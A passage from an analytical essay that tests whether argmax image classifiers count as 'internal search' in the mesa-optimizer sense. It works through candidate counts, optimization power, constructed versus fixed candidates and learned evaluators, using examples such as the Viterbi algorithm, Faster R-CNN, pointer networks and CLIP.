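Anyone who has read the program would expect these results, but they do distinguish the classifier from Putnam's rock. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do between 12:00 and 12:07, whereas argmax returns the largest of any three numbers, including combinations that no picture could produce. (With these weights, the fox logit always equals the cat logit minus twice the dog logit, so no picture gives 2, 3 and 0.) Each logit also has its own place in memory and can vary while the others stay fixed, as Chalmers required. *When Do Learned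 Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable of the algorithm, but here we already know where each score is.

The logits also differ from the false carry variable. Llama could add almost as well without that variable, but if we set all three logits to zero, the classifier gives every picture the same output.

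One could quibble about whether the network itself does the selecting. Sutter and colleagues count argmax as part of the translation between network and algorithm, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) treats networks as causal models that output logits. On this view, the trained network produces only the scores, and a line of ordinary code picks the label. This makes no difference to whether the whole classifier selects, because that line runs every time. It matters more if internal search is understood as something that training produces, because gradient descent set the weights but did not write the argmax.

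We can apply the same test to the alternative versions of the classifier that have no list of options. The small decision tree gives every picture the same label as the original classifier does, but it stores only two features and the results of its checks. It has no fox score that could change while the cat and dog scores stay the same, so nothing in it corresponds to the last row of the table. The tree therefore doesn't implement the three-score algorithm, and the two programs differ causally even though they behave identically.

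The sigmoid unit for cats and dogs is a harder case. It computes the first feature minus the second, and with the original weights those features equal the cat and dog logits. Raising the second feature from 1 to 3 changes the result from 1 to −1 and the label to "dog", just as raising a dog score would. The unit might therefore be comparing two scores, but many pairs of weight vectors share the difference (1, −1), and nothing in the unit determines which pair produces the scores. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that alignments between a network and an algorithm are not unique. In a softmax layer, by contrast, the stored weights determine which scores the network uses.

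So the reply that evaluation and selection are only a way of describing the network is wrong for a classifier that computes its logits separately. The description may still explain little. Given the logits, it perfectly predicts the classifier's label for any picture, but it doesn't predict which logits a new picture will get, because those depend on the earlier layers.

### Whether anything generates the candidates

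The generate step is more doubtful, because the builder fixed the list of classes in advance. A different picture changes the logits and may change the label, but the list stays the same.

One can answer that a stored list is a degenerate generator, which produces the same candidates every time. Causal models allow this, since Geiger and colleagues let a variable with no causes take its value from a constant function, and we can still intervene on such a variable. We can likewise intervene on the list by removing "cat". The classifier then has to choose between dog at 1 and fox at 0, and it outputs "dog", as an algorithm with the shorter list would. Game-playing programs often do something similar when they rule out illegal moves before choosing. On this answer, the classifier has all three steps.

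The opposite answer is that the classifier has no generator. Evaluation passed the counterfactual test because the scores change in the right way when the picture changes. A generator that produces the same list for every picture has no such pattern to check. Chalmers grants that every system, even a rock, implements a trivial automaton with only one state. A generator that can produce only one list is hardly more than that, so if it counts as generating, a rock does too. On this view, removing "cat" from the list would change the program rather than intervene on one of its steps. The bottle cap offers some support, because its design, like the classifier's list, was settled before it went into use.

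No experiment on the classifier can decide between these answers, because they predict the same result for every intervention. They differ on whether "generate" requires something to happen during the run or only requires that options be available. The first answer fits the 2019 definition better, since that definition doesn't mention generating. The second seems the better reading of the three-step version, because it treats generating as more than having options available. But anyone who adopts it has to say what counts as producing a candidate, and may have to deny that a route planner is searching when it compares three ready-made routes.

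## Requiring many candidates

Even if a stored list of labels counts as a set of candidates, the cat, dog and fox classifier has only three. An obvious fix is to require many candidates, based on the word "large" in NicholasKees and janus's description of search.

One sensible reason to care about the number of candidates is that the best of a larger set tends to be more extreme on the criterion used to choose it. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that take extreme actions to maximise an objective, and a system that compares only a few options is less likely to find an extreme one.

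"Many" could mean more than one, more than some threshold, or more than anyone could check one by one. Requiring more than one candidate excludes rocks, as the 2022 scheme did by setting aside one-option "reactions". It doesn't exclude any classifiers, because every classifier has at least two classes to choose from.

### Two plans and a thousand labels

A threshold on the number of candidates would have to be high enough to exclude ordinary classifiers, some of which have very many. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives "sea snake", "sandwich" and "leopard" as examples. Language models choose among more candidates, called tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts the vocabularies of GPT-5 and Llama 4 at about 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*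 (2025) gives 201,088 for both of its models. In extreme classification, which companies use to recommend products or match search queries to advertisements, there can be millions of labels. Zhang, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *ELMO*, introduced a dataset with 8.6 million labels, to their knowledge the largest public one.

We can express these counts in bits. A choice among $N$ options corresponds to $\log_2 N$ bits, so doubling the number of options adds one bit.

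| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| a person weighing two plans | 2 | 1.0 |
| cat, dog or fox | 3 | 1.6 |
| White's first move in chess | 20 | 4.3 |
| an ImageNet class | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| a gpt-oss token | 201,088 | 17.6 |
| a label in the largest *ELMO* dataset | 8,600,000 | 23.0 |

Suppose the person in the first row has to get to a wedding and can either take the train or drive. They imagine a train journey with a tight connection they might miss, then two dull hours on the motorway that would get them there on time, and they decide to drive. They are clearly evaluating plans by their results, and their choice is evidence of what they want. But they consider only two candidates, so any threshold low enough to include them also includes every classifier in the table, including the ImageNet classifier.

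The person would weigh the two plans in the same way if a friend had suggested both. This is a reason not to count the enormous space of things the person might have done as candidates. Counting everything a system might output would also classify some unlikely systems as searchers. For example, a network that forecasts the temperature as a 32-bit number has up to about 4.3 billion possible outputs, but it doesn't compare any of them.

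### Optimization power

A better-known way of counting in bits comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering over them. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened, divide by the total to find how small a target the process hit, and convert the result to bits:

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the actual one}}.$$

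A process that hits the best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted 3 bits of optimization, and one that hits the second best has exerted 2. When outcomes are not equally likely, we add up the probabilities of those at least as good as the one reached, instead of counting them. The measure is then how surprising such a good result would be without optimization.

We could apply this to a classifier by treating the labels as outcomes and the logits as the preference ordering. The ImageNet classifier always outputs its top-ranked label, so it exerts 10 bits of optimization power on every picture. A network with random weights also exerts 10 bits, although its labels are nonsense, because it too outputs the label its own logits rank highest. Measured this way, optimization power depends only on the number of labels.

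We could instead rank the true label first and all the others equal last. A correct answer then scores 10 bits and a wrong one scores none. This rewards accuracy, but a printed table with the right answer for each picture would score as high as the network. The person's score also changes, depending on what we count as an outcome. If the outcomes are the two plans, driving scores 1 bit, which is less than the classifier's 10. If they are all the ways the person could have moved around that day, and only one in a million would have got them to the wedding on time, driving scores about 20 bits, which is more.

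Yudkowsky did not offer the measure as a test for search. One reader commented that climbing a single hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both results were equally unlikely by chance. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to describe the space relative to a particular way of searching it. He noted that a program can now play provably correct checkers, and said that by the reader's reasoning checkers would require no optimization power. The measure does not depend on how a process reaches its result, which is an advantage for his purpose, but a definition of internal search has to depend on that method.

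His post also gives a condition that doesn't depend on bits. He wrote that it is useful to talk about optimization when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. An accurate classifier meets this condition too, since anyone who sees that a photograph shows a leopard can predict the label without computing the logits.

### More labelings than anyone could check

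The remaining proposal is to require more candidates than anyone could check one by one. This excludes the classifiers in the table, because a computer can easily score 8.6 million labels, but some equally ordinary programs meet the requirement.

One argmax classifier labels each word in a sentence with a part of speech. With twenty words and ten possible tags for each, there are $10^{20}$ ways to label the sentence. A computer that scored a billion labelings a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. Yet the Viterbi algorithm finds the best labeling in about 2,000 steps.

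It can do so when the score of a labeling is a sum of two kinds of terms. Let $e_t(j)$ say how well tag $j$ fits word $t$, and let $a(i,j)$ say how well tag $j$ follows tag $i$. The algorithm works through the sentence from left to right. For each word and tag, it computes $V_t(j)$, the score of the best labeling of the first $t$ words that ends in tag $j$:

$$V_1(j) = e_1(j), \qquad V_t(j) = e_t(j) + \max_i \big[V_{t-1}(i) + a(i,j)\big].$$

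In a simple example, each word in "dogs chase cats" can be tagged only as a noun or a verb. A change of tag between neighbouring words adds 2, and a repeated tag adds nothing.

| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| fit as noun | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| fit as verb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| best total ending in noun | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| best total ending in verb | 0 | 6 | 7 |

For "chase" as a verb, the algorithm compares a preceding noun (3 + 2 = 5) with a preceding verb (0 + 0 = 0), keeps the noun, records that choice, and adds the fit of 1 to get 6. At the end, it takes the larger of the final scores, 11 and 7, and follows the recorded choices backwards to get noun, verb, noun. A separate classifier for each word would label "chase" a noun, and the resulting labeling scores only 8.

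The algorithm saves work by discarding partial labelings. Once "noun, noun" scores higher than "verb, noun" for the first two words, no later word can reverse the result, because both continue from the same tag. In the sentence with twenty words, there are 100 ways to label the first two, and the algorithm keeps ten. Each of the other 90 is the beginning of $10^{18}$ complete labelings, so discarding them rules out nine tenths of all complete labelings. Over the whole sentence, the algorithm makes 19 × 10 × 10 = 1,900 such comparisons, plus a few at each end. It computes totals for only ten complete labelings, when it reaches the last word.

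There is a good case for calling the Viterbi algorithm search. If we draw the possible tags for each word as a column of points, a labeling is a path from left to right, and the algorithm finds the best path. A*, a standard example of search, also finds best paths. However, the Viterbi algorithm performs the same additions in the same order for every sentence of a given length, whereas A* uses its results so far to choose where to look next.

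The generate-and-evaluate definition fits the Viterbi algorithm less well than it fits a classifier, because the definition requires the system to score its candidates and the algorithm scores almost none of the $10^{20}$ labelings. No system can score every candidate when there are too many to check, so anyone who requires that many candidates must also let scoring parts or groups of them count as evaluation.

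Even then, the number of candidates alone doesn't exclude classifiers. If we set all the $a(i,j)$ to zero, neighbouring tags no longer affect each other, and the best labeling gives every word its own best tag. Twenty separate classifiers can then pick the best of the same $10^{20}$ labelings by computing 200 scores. If the classifiers are yes-or-no, 67 of them have more than $10^{20}$ possible combined outputs. The numbers are much larger in extreme classification, where systems usually assign several labels at once. *HASTE* (Ullah, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a separate yes-or-no output for each of 8.6 million labels, which gives $2^{8,600,000}$ possible subsets. It would be strange to count a group of classifiers as search if each one alone doesn't count.

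We could require the parts of a candidate to interact, as neighbouring tags do. That would exclude the row of classifiers and keep the Viterbi algorithm, so the definition would no longer be trivial. We could also require that no efficient shortcut exists. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) describes such a problem. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways (52 for the word "Tokens" in Llama 2), and the task is to find the split that a language model considers most likely. Efficient methods exist for some simple probability distributions, but in a language model the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so two beginnings that end in the same token are not interchangeable. The paper shows that the problem is computationally hard for such models and uses branch-and-bound search, which discards a whole group of candidates when even an optimistic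 estimate of the best one is too low. Requiring this much difficulty would exclude the Viterbi algorithm, but it would also exclude A* on an ordinary road map, because the shortest route can be found efficiently too. Neither requirement resolves the case of the person who has two ways to get to a wedding.

### Searching the output layer

Engineers sometimes run a real search algorithm to find a classifier's argmax. If we ignore biases, the highest logit belongs to the class whose weight vector $w_k$ has the largest inner product with $h$, written $w_k \cdot h$. Finding that vector is called maximum inner product search. *Clustering is Efficient for Approximate Maximum Inner Product Search* (2015) observed that picking a language model's most probable words is such a problem. *Local Orthogonal Decomposition for Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) mentions classification tasks with millions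 or even billions of classes.

Loretz and Hochreiter (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Inference via Vector Index Based Output Embeddings*, replaced the output layers of several small language models with such a search. They built a graph that links each token's weight vector to up to 32 similar ones. Once the model has computed $h$, the algorithm starts from a fixed point and moves greedily along links towards vectors with a larger inner product with $h$. It begins on a sparse upper level with long links, to reach the right region quickly, then descends to denser levels to refine the result, keeping a list of up to 200 promising tokens. On an ordinary processor, the smallest model they tested produced text up to 82% faster. Across five models, the search found at least 99% of the tokens that belonged in the top two.

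This algorithm clearly searches, and it scores fewer candidates than the ordinary layer does. Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *FlashHead*. They sorted the 128,256 tokens of a Llama model into 8,016 clusters of 16. For each new token, their program scores the clusters, picks 512 of them and scores only the 8,192 tokens inside. That makes 16,208 scores, about an eighth of the usual number. Adding a search algorithm can therefore reduce the number of candidates a system scores.

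Researchers' terminology doesn't settle whether the ordinary layer searches. Loretz and Hochreiter call scoring every token an exhaustive search, which fits the triviality objection. Ullah and colleagues contrast scoring every label with "candidate generation and reranking", which suggests that the ordinary layer generates no candidates.

In any case, the graph search is not *internal* search in the sense that matters to Hubinger and colleagues, because gradient descent did not produce it. Loretz and Hochreiter built the graph from the finished weights after training and did not change the layers that compute $h$. Someone could delete the graph, go back to scoring every token and get nearly the same text more slowly. If the graph made the network a mesa-optimizer, an engineer could change whether the same trained weights counted as one just by changing the output code.

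### Classes that can never win

So far, every row in a classifier's last layer has counted as one candidate. But some rows can never produce the output.

Suppose we add a wolf to the cat, dog and fox classifier and give it the average of the other three weight vectors, (2/3, −1/3). For the original picture, with $h = (2, 1)$, the wolf's logit is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the average of 2, 1 and 0. The same holds for every picture, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. At best, the wolf can tie when all the logits are equal. More generally, if there are no biases, a class can never win when its weight vector lies inside the shape whose corners are other classes' weight vectors. (A bias can rescue it. With a bias of 1, the wolf wins at $h = (0, 0)$.)

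In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such classes unargmaxable and look for them in 150 public models, accounting for biases. They found none in the seven language models and some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Most of the affected tokens were rare junk, such as odd strings of accented letters. One exception was "erecti", a fragment of English words that one Bulgarian-to-English model could never rank first.

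Having many classes doesn't mean that some can never win. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two features are enough for a model to rank any token first, whatever the size of its vocabulary. For example, if all the weight vectors lie on a circle, none lies inside the shape formed by the others, and each wins when $h$ points in its direction.

Whether the wolf is a candidate depends on how we define "candidate". The program computes the wolf's score and compares it with the others, and if we raised its logit to 10 by hand, the label would change to "wolf". By the intervention test, the wolf is as much a candidate as the cat. But no feature vector can make the wolf the sole winner, so it is hardly an option in normal use.

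A threshold is problematic whether or not unargmaxable classes count as candidates. If they count, anyone can meet the threshold by padding the list. Adding 997 classes with weight vectors inside the triangle formed by those of cat, dog and fox would give the classifier 1,000 candidates without changing how it labels any picture, apart from exact ties. If they don't count, we must work out which classes can win before we can count the candidates. The ImageNet classifier would probably still pass.

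The same geometry affects systems that assign several labels at once. *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) gives the example of three yes-or-no labels computed from two features. Each label divides the plane of possible feature vectors with a straight line through the origin. Three such lines make at most six regions, but there are eight combinations of labels, so at least two can never occur. A system with millions of labels and far fewer features therefore can't output most of the subsets it nominally chooses among. The number it can output is still enormous. With 768 features, a typical number, 768 labels with linearly independent weight vectors can occur in all $2^{768}$ combinations.

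### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Search doesn't require a large number of candidates, because a person can search with two. A large number isn't sufficient either, because a row of independent classifiers has more possible outputs than anyone could list. Having more than one candidate is plausibly necessary, though only across a system's work as a whole, since a chess program is still a search program when it has a single legal move. Few systems fail that condition. Large numbers matter mainly as evidence of how a system works. If a system reliably finds the best of more candidates than it could score, and the parts of each candidate interact, then it must have some procedure other than scoring the whole list, and that procedure would distinguish it from an argmax classifier.

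## Requiring candidates that are not fixed in advance

The cat, dog and fox classifier scores the same three labels for every picture, because someone chose them before the network saw any pictures. We could exclude it by requiring a system to come up with its own candidates. The word "generate" in the generate-and-evaluate definition would then add a requirement of its own, which would exclude a classifier with a million fixed labels as well as one with three.

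### Selecting a solution or constructing one

A clear early version of this distinction comes from research on expert systems, programs that solve specialists' problems using rules supplied by specialists. *Heuristic Classification* (Clancey, 1985) examined twelve of these programs and found that they shared a method in which the program "selects from a set of pre-enumerated solutions". MYCIN, for instance, identified bacteria by comparing laboratory results with a stored hierarchy of known organisms. It would never propose an organism missing from the hierarchy, even if that was the right answer.

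Other programs construct their solutions. Clancey's medical example is a patient with several diseases at once. A list of 100 diseases contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and diseases can mask or add to each other's effects, so a program can't realistically store every combination. It has to assemble a description of the patient's illness from parts. A separate part of MYCIN also constructed solutions by generating combinations of drugs. GRUNDY, which recommended books, only selected from existing ones, and Clancey remarks that it would have had to write a new book to construct a solution.

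A program that selects its answer could also be said to construct something, the chain of reasoning from the data to that answer. Clancey replies that this depends on "a point of view about what is a solution". If a program has only one way of extending its chains, he counts it as only selecting the endpoint. A constructive program needs either a generator of whole solutions or several operations to choose among as it builds one.

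Clancey did not offer this as a test for search. He describes MYCIN's search as exhaustive, and he writes of programs searching forwards from the data or backwards from the listed solutions. He also thought that experience could move a task from one category to the other, because an expert who has solved many design problems may simply remember a design that works. (Here he follows Amarel, who in 1978 had distinguished "derivation" problems from "formation" problems.) Using the distinction to define search is an extra step, and there are at least three ways to take it:

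1. Varying list: the set of candidates changes with the input.
2. Construction: the system builds its candidates from parts as it runs.
3. Shortlist: the system scores only some of a larger stock of options, and something inside it determines which.

Candidates can vary with the input even if they could all be listed in advance. A chess program's list of legal moves changes with the position, but a programmer could write down every possible move beforehand (knight from g1 to f3, and so on). The 2022 scheme that treats a rock as a system with one proposal doesn't settle which sense of "not fixed in advance" to use, since it allows proposals to be fixed or flexible.

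### How options come to mind

Psychologists have measured how people come up with options separately from how they evaluate them. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, divide many decisions into generating options, evaluating them and choosing the best, which are the three steps of the generate-and-evaluate definition. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, asked what determines which options come to mind. They suspected that people draw on a rough memory of how good each option has usually been, then work out how good it would be now for only the few that come to mind.

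In the first of their nine experiments, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation of 0.07), so the researchers could separate their effects.

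Among the 185 people in the analysis, general liking was about three times as strong as suitability in predicting which foods came to mind. The final choice followed suitability. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the middle of the suitability scale and 3% below it, and general liking had no clear effect on the choice.

Nobody can list all the foods a person might have thought of, so other experiments used the months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, for which the best answer is May. Months worth more points came to mind more often, although the instructions stressed that the points were irrelevant to the new question. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. The effect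 on what came to mind was small, and only just statistically significant in each of three experiments, which had 1,023 participants in total. All nine experiments also relied on people's memories of what they had considered.

In another experiment, some people were asked to name the meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others the meal they would least want. The people asked for the worst meal were over six times more likely to think of foods they liked than the people asked for the best meal were to think of foods they disliked.

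Some things affect which options people consider but not how they choose among them. An argmax classifier does not show this pattern, since its list of options never changes.

The months example also shows that a fixed list doesn't rule out generation. Everyone knew the same twelve options, but only some came to mind, so people chose from a shortlist. That shortlist depended partly on old rewards irrelevant to the question, and in the dental experiment ordinary preferences affected it more than the restrictions did. A requirement that candidates be tailored to the current input would therefore describe human choice rather poorly.

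Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why a shortlist is useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action's current value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates everything can act only once, though it picks the best action. An agent that relies on memory alone can act 41 times, but less well. Unless memory was a perfect guide, the best agents evaluated between 2 and 12 actions per decision.

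Like the agent that evaluates everything, an argmax classifier scores every candidate, which is practical because each logit takes little compute. Loretz and Hochreiter's graph of tokens acts as a shortlist, so a language model meets the shortlist requirement with the graph but not without it.

The shortlist requirement excludes ordinary classifiers, but by definition it also excludes exhaustive search, the simplest kind of search. A program that evaluates 999 of 1,000 options would count as searching, but would no longer count if it also evaluated the last one.

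### A detector that proposes boxes

Object detectors are close relatives of image classifiers, and some of them generate candidates by any reasonable standard. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, built one that draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels it. It works in five steps:

1. The first layers turn the photograph into a grid of features. A photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels gives a grid of about 60 by 40.
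2. At each point of the grid, the network starts from nine standard boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 anchors.
3. A part of the network called the region proposal network moves and stretches each anchor to fit whatever seems to be there. It also gives each box a score for how likely it is to contain an object.
4. Where boxes overlap heavily, the program keeps the one with the highest score. About 2,000 remain.
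5. The 300 best go to a second part of the network, which scores each one as a cat, a bus and so on, or as background.

Suppose an anchor is 128 pixels wide and its centre is 100 pixels from the picture's left edge. If the network outputs 0.25 for the horizontal shift and 0.2 for the horizontal stretch, the new centre is at 100 + 0.25 × 128 = 132 and the new width is 128 × $e^{0.2}$ ≈ 156. The network computes this box as it runs instead of storing it in advance, so the detector's candidates vary with the picture. Only a shortlist of them reaches the second part.

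Ren and colleagues also measured what each part of the proposal step contributes. They kept the second part of the system fixed, changed only the boxes it received, and recorded the mean average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy.

| Boxes passed on | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| adjusted, highest scores | 300 | 56.8% |
| adjusted, highest scores | 100 | 55.1% |
| adjusted, chosen at random | 100 | 44.6% |
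| adjusted, chosen at random | 1,000 | 55.8% |
| anchors without adjustment | 300 | 52.1% |

The scores matter a lot when only 100 boxes go through and very little when 1,000 do, as one would expect of a shortlist. The adjustments matter too. As with the dinners and months, an experimenter can change which candidates the system considers without changing the final evaluation.

Few people would call any of this planning, since the detector labels parts of a photograph and step 5 is an ordinary argmax classifier applied 300 times. We excluded the graph of tokens because engineers attached it to a finished network, but we can't exclude this example for the same reason. Gradient descent trained the region proposal network to propose and score boxes, although people designed the anchors and the rule about overlaps.

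If the real candidates are the anchors, which are the same for every photograph of a given size, then the last row of the table describes a detector with fixed candidates, and the first row describes the same detector with adjustments added. The adjustments raise accuracy by less than five percentage points, a small gain for a change that is supposed to turn a detector that doesn't search into one that does.

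A bolder reply is that the detector does search, but then search would be a poor warning sign, because a detector is no more likely than a classifier to have a goal in the sense that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The reply does fit everyday usage, in which looking for objects in a photograph is a search. Ren and colleagues also write that the proposal network tells the rest of the system "where to look", and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as generating proposals.

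### Options that arrive with the input

In some networks, the list of options changes only because the user supplies it each time. We can make the small classifier work this way by reversing the roles of pictures and classes. Suppose we keep only the cat's weight vector, (1, 0), and give the network three pictures with the features (2, 1), (4, 1) and (0, 4). Their cat scores are 2, 4 and 0, so the network picks the second picture as the most catlike. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the candidates are now the pictures in the input, so five pictures would give five candidates.

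Pointer networks, which Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, introduced, do something similar. Their output is a sequence of items from the input. One of the tasks was to find the convex hull of a set of points, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them, by listing the points on its edge in order. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of classes, so it would need retraining whenever the number of points changed. A pointer network instead computes a score for each input point $j$:

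$$u_j = v \cdot \tanh(W_1 e_j + W_2 d).$$

Here $e_j$ is the network's summary of point $j$, $d$ is a summary of its progress so far, and $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned in training. The function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. Softmax then gives each point a probability. Vinyals and colleagues trained a single network on sets of 5 to 50 points. It found the exact hull for 92.0% of 5-point sets and 69.6% of 50-point sets. With 500 points it found the exact hull only 1.3% of the time, but its shapes covered 99.2% of the correct area.

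At each step, this is an argmax classifier whose classes are the points it has just received. It meets the varying-list requirement, even though choosing one of seven points is no more like planning than choosing one of seven animals.

CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, makes the problem plainer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how it classifies pictures without being trained on a particular list of classes. The user supplies the class names, and a program puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a fox". One part of CLIP turns each phrase into a vector, another does the same for the picture, and the output is the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. The best version reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero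 (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, call CLIP a standard building block and classify pictures the same way.

The 2021 paper points out that this is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text. The vector for "A photo of a fox" serves as the fox row in the last layer. CLIP computes these vectors once and reuses them for every later picture, so they "function as static classification weights" (*Generative Models*, 2026).

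Suppose someone gives CLIP the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox" and then uses it to classify 1,000 pictures. The candidates arrive with the first picture and are already in memory for the other 999. CLIP compares every picture with the same three vectors in the same way, so it would be strange to count only the first classification as search.

Any classifier can meet this requirement if we treat its weights as part of the input. For example, we could move the six weights of the cat, dog and fox classifier into a file and ask users to upload it with each picture. The candidates would then vary with the input, but the labels would stay the same. Whether the candidates vary with the input depends on where we draw the boundary between the input and the program, so the requirement is useless as a test for search.

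One fix is to require that the system itself produce the varying list. This excludes CLIP and a single step of a pointer network, but the object detector still qualifies. It also excludes the wedding guest from the previous section if a friend suggested both plans.

### Keys, codes and cubes

Some obvious searches use only options that were known beforehand. Imagine someone with a ring of ten keys who wants to find the one that turns most smoothly in a lock. They try all ten and keep the best. The keys are the same for every lock, nobody assembles them on the spot, and none goes untried, so this search fails all three versions of the requirement. (Someone who only wanted to open the door would stop at the first key that worked, which might count as using a shortlist. But stopping early can't be what makes trying keys a search.)

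Games and puzzles seem to provide more examples. A Rubik's Cube has six faces, and each can turn in three ways, so the player always chooses from the same 18 turns. A program that looks three turns ahead is clearly searching, yet its list of turns never changes.

A good reply is that the program's candidates are sequences of turns, which it constructs. From 18 turns it can make 18³ = 5,832 sequences of three. Clancey quotes a similar point from Greeno and Simon about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs to reach a given arrangement. The player already knows the arrangement and has to work out how to construct it with a limited set of moves. If the solution is the sequence of moves, the player has to build it.

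The reply doesn't cover a program that looks only one turn ahead. Such a program tries each of the 18 turns on a simulated cube, scores the results and makes the best turn. Its candidates are single turns from a fixed list, but most programmers would still call it a shallow search. The program does work out the 18 resulting positions afresh each time, but it does so as part of evaluating the turns. Counting those positions as the candidates would therefore rely on a property of the evaluator. The reply doesn't cover the ring of keys either, because trying a key is a single step.

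Whether a program constructs its candidates also depends on how someone writes it. A three-digit lock has 1,000 codes. A robot can build each code from digits by counting up from 000, or it can read the same codes in the same order from a printed list. It opens the lock at the same moment either way, but it constructs its candidates only when it counts. With twenty digits, the list would be too long to print, so the distinction would matter in practice. Clancey seems to have seen it this way, since he advised engineers to ask whether they could *practically* list the solutions in advance.

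Pointer networks can also plan a tour of a set of cities by adding one city at a time, which raises a related difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several promising partial tours and extends each of them. Without it, the network extends a single tour, picking the city with the highest score at each step. We could describe its candidates as the possible next cities, which the user supplied, or as the partial tours ending in those cities, which the network has just built. The same ambiguity applies to a language model that always outputs its most probable token, since we could treat each candidate as a token or as the text so far with that token added.

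A stricter construction requirement avoids this ambiguity. The system must build candidates in several steps and compare candidates that differ in more than the last step. Clancey's account gives some support for this requirement, because he says constructive programs need somewhere to keep a partly assembled solution and operations for reasoning about its fragments. The stricter requirement excludes every argmax classifier, the object detector (which makes each box in one step) and the pointer network without beam search. It still includes beam search, the three-turn cube program and the Viterbi algorithm, which compares labelings of a sentence that may differ in many words.

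This version of the requirement is the only one that separates the clear cases of planning from ordinary classifiers without depending on who supplied the list of candidates. A network that meets it does something an argmax classifier doesn't. But it still excludes the ring of keys, the one-turn program and the wedding guest with two ready-made plans, so a network that fails it might still be searching.

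## Requiring a learned or separate evaluation

We could restrict the evaluator, the part of the system that assigns the scores, instead of the candidates. One suggestion is that it must be learned, because the worry about internal search concerns a criterion that no human chose.

Requiring the evaluation to be learned excludes no trained classifier, because gradient descent sets the weights in the last layer. But it does exclude standard examples of search whose scoring someone wrote by hand, such as a textbook chess program that counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9, or a textbook A* program that adds up distances from a road map.

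Requiring a learned evaluation also concerns a program's history rather than its structure. Suppose an engineer typed six weights into the cat, dog and fox classifier and happened to choose the numbers that training would have found. The hand-written and trained programs would be identical, but only the trained one would have a learned evaluator. Hubinger and colleagues wanted the word "optimizer" to depend on the algorithm a system runs. Whether training or a programmer is responsible for the scores is a separate question.

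### One evaluator for every candidate

A chess program applies the same evaluation function to every position it considers. The small classifier seems to work differently, since it has separate weights for cats, dogs and foxes. We could therefore require internal search to use a single evaluator that scores every candidate.

However, the classifier meets this requirement if we describe it slightly differently. Let the evaluator be the function

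$$f(w, h) = w \cdot h,$$

which takes a description of a candidate and a description of the picture. For $h = (2, 1)$, calling it with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2) gives 2, 1 and 0, the usual three logits. Only the description of the candidate changes from one call to the next, just as only the position changes when a chess program evaluates several moves. Biases are no obstacle, because we can add $b_k$ to the end of $w_k$ and a 1 to the end of $h$. CLIP really does work this way, with descriptions that come from text.

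The same choice arises in game-playing networks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven video games from screen images. Some earlier networks took the game state and one action as inputs and computed that action's value. This evaluator is shared across actions, but the whole network has to run once for each action, and some of these games have 18. Mnih and colleagues instead gave their network a separate output for each action, so that one forward pass produces all the values.

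If sharing an evaluator were the test for search, this change to save computing time would have turned a network that searches into one that doesn't. We can also easily undo the change by wrapping the newer network in a function that takes a screen and an action, runs the network and returns only the output for that action. The wrapped version calls one evaluator 18 times per move and makes the same choices.

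One could object that the fox weights are a recipe for scoring foxes, not a description of them. By contrast, we can describe a chess position without knowing how any program would score it. The objection is fair, but it adds a requirement beyond a shared evaluator.

### Candidates that were not in the training data

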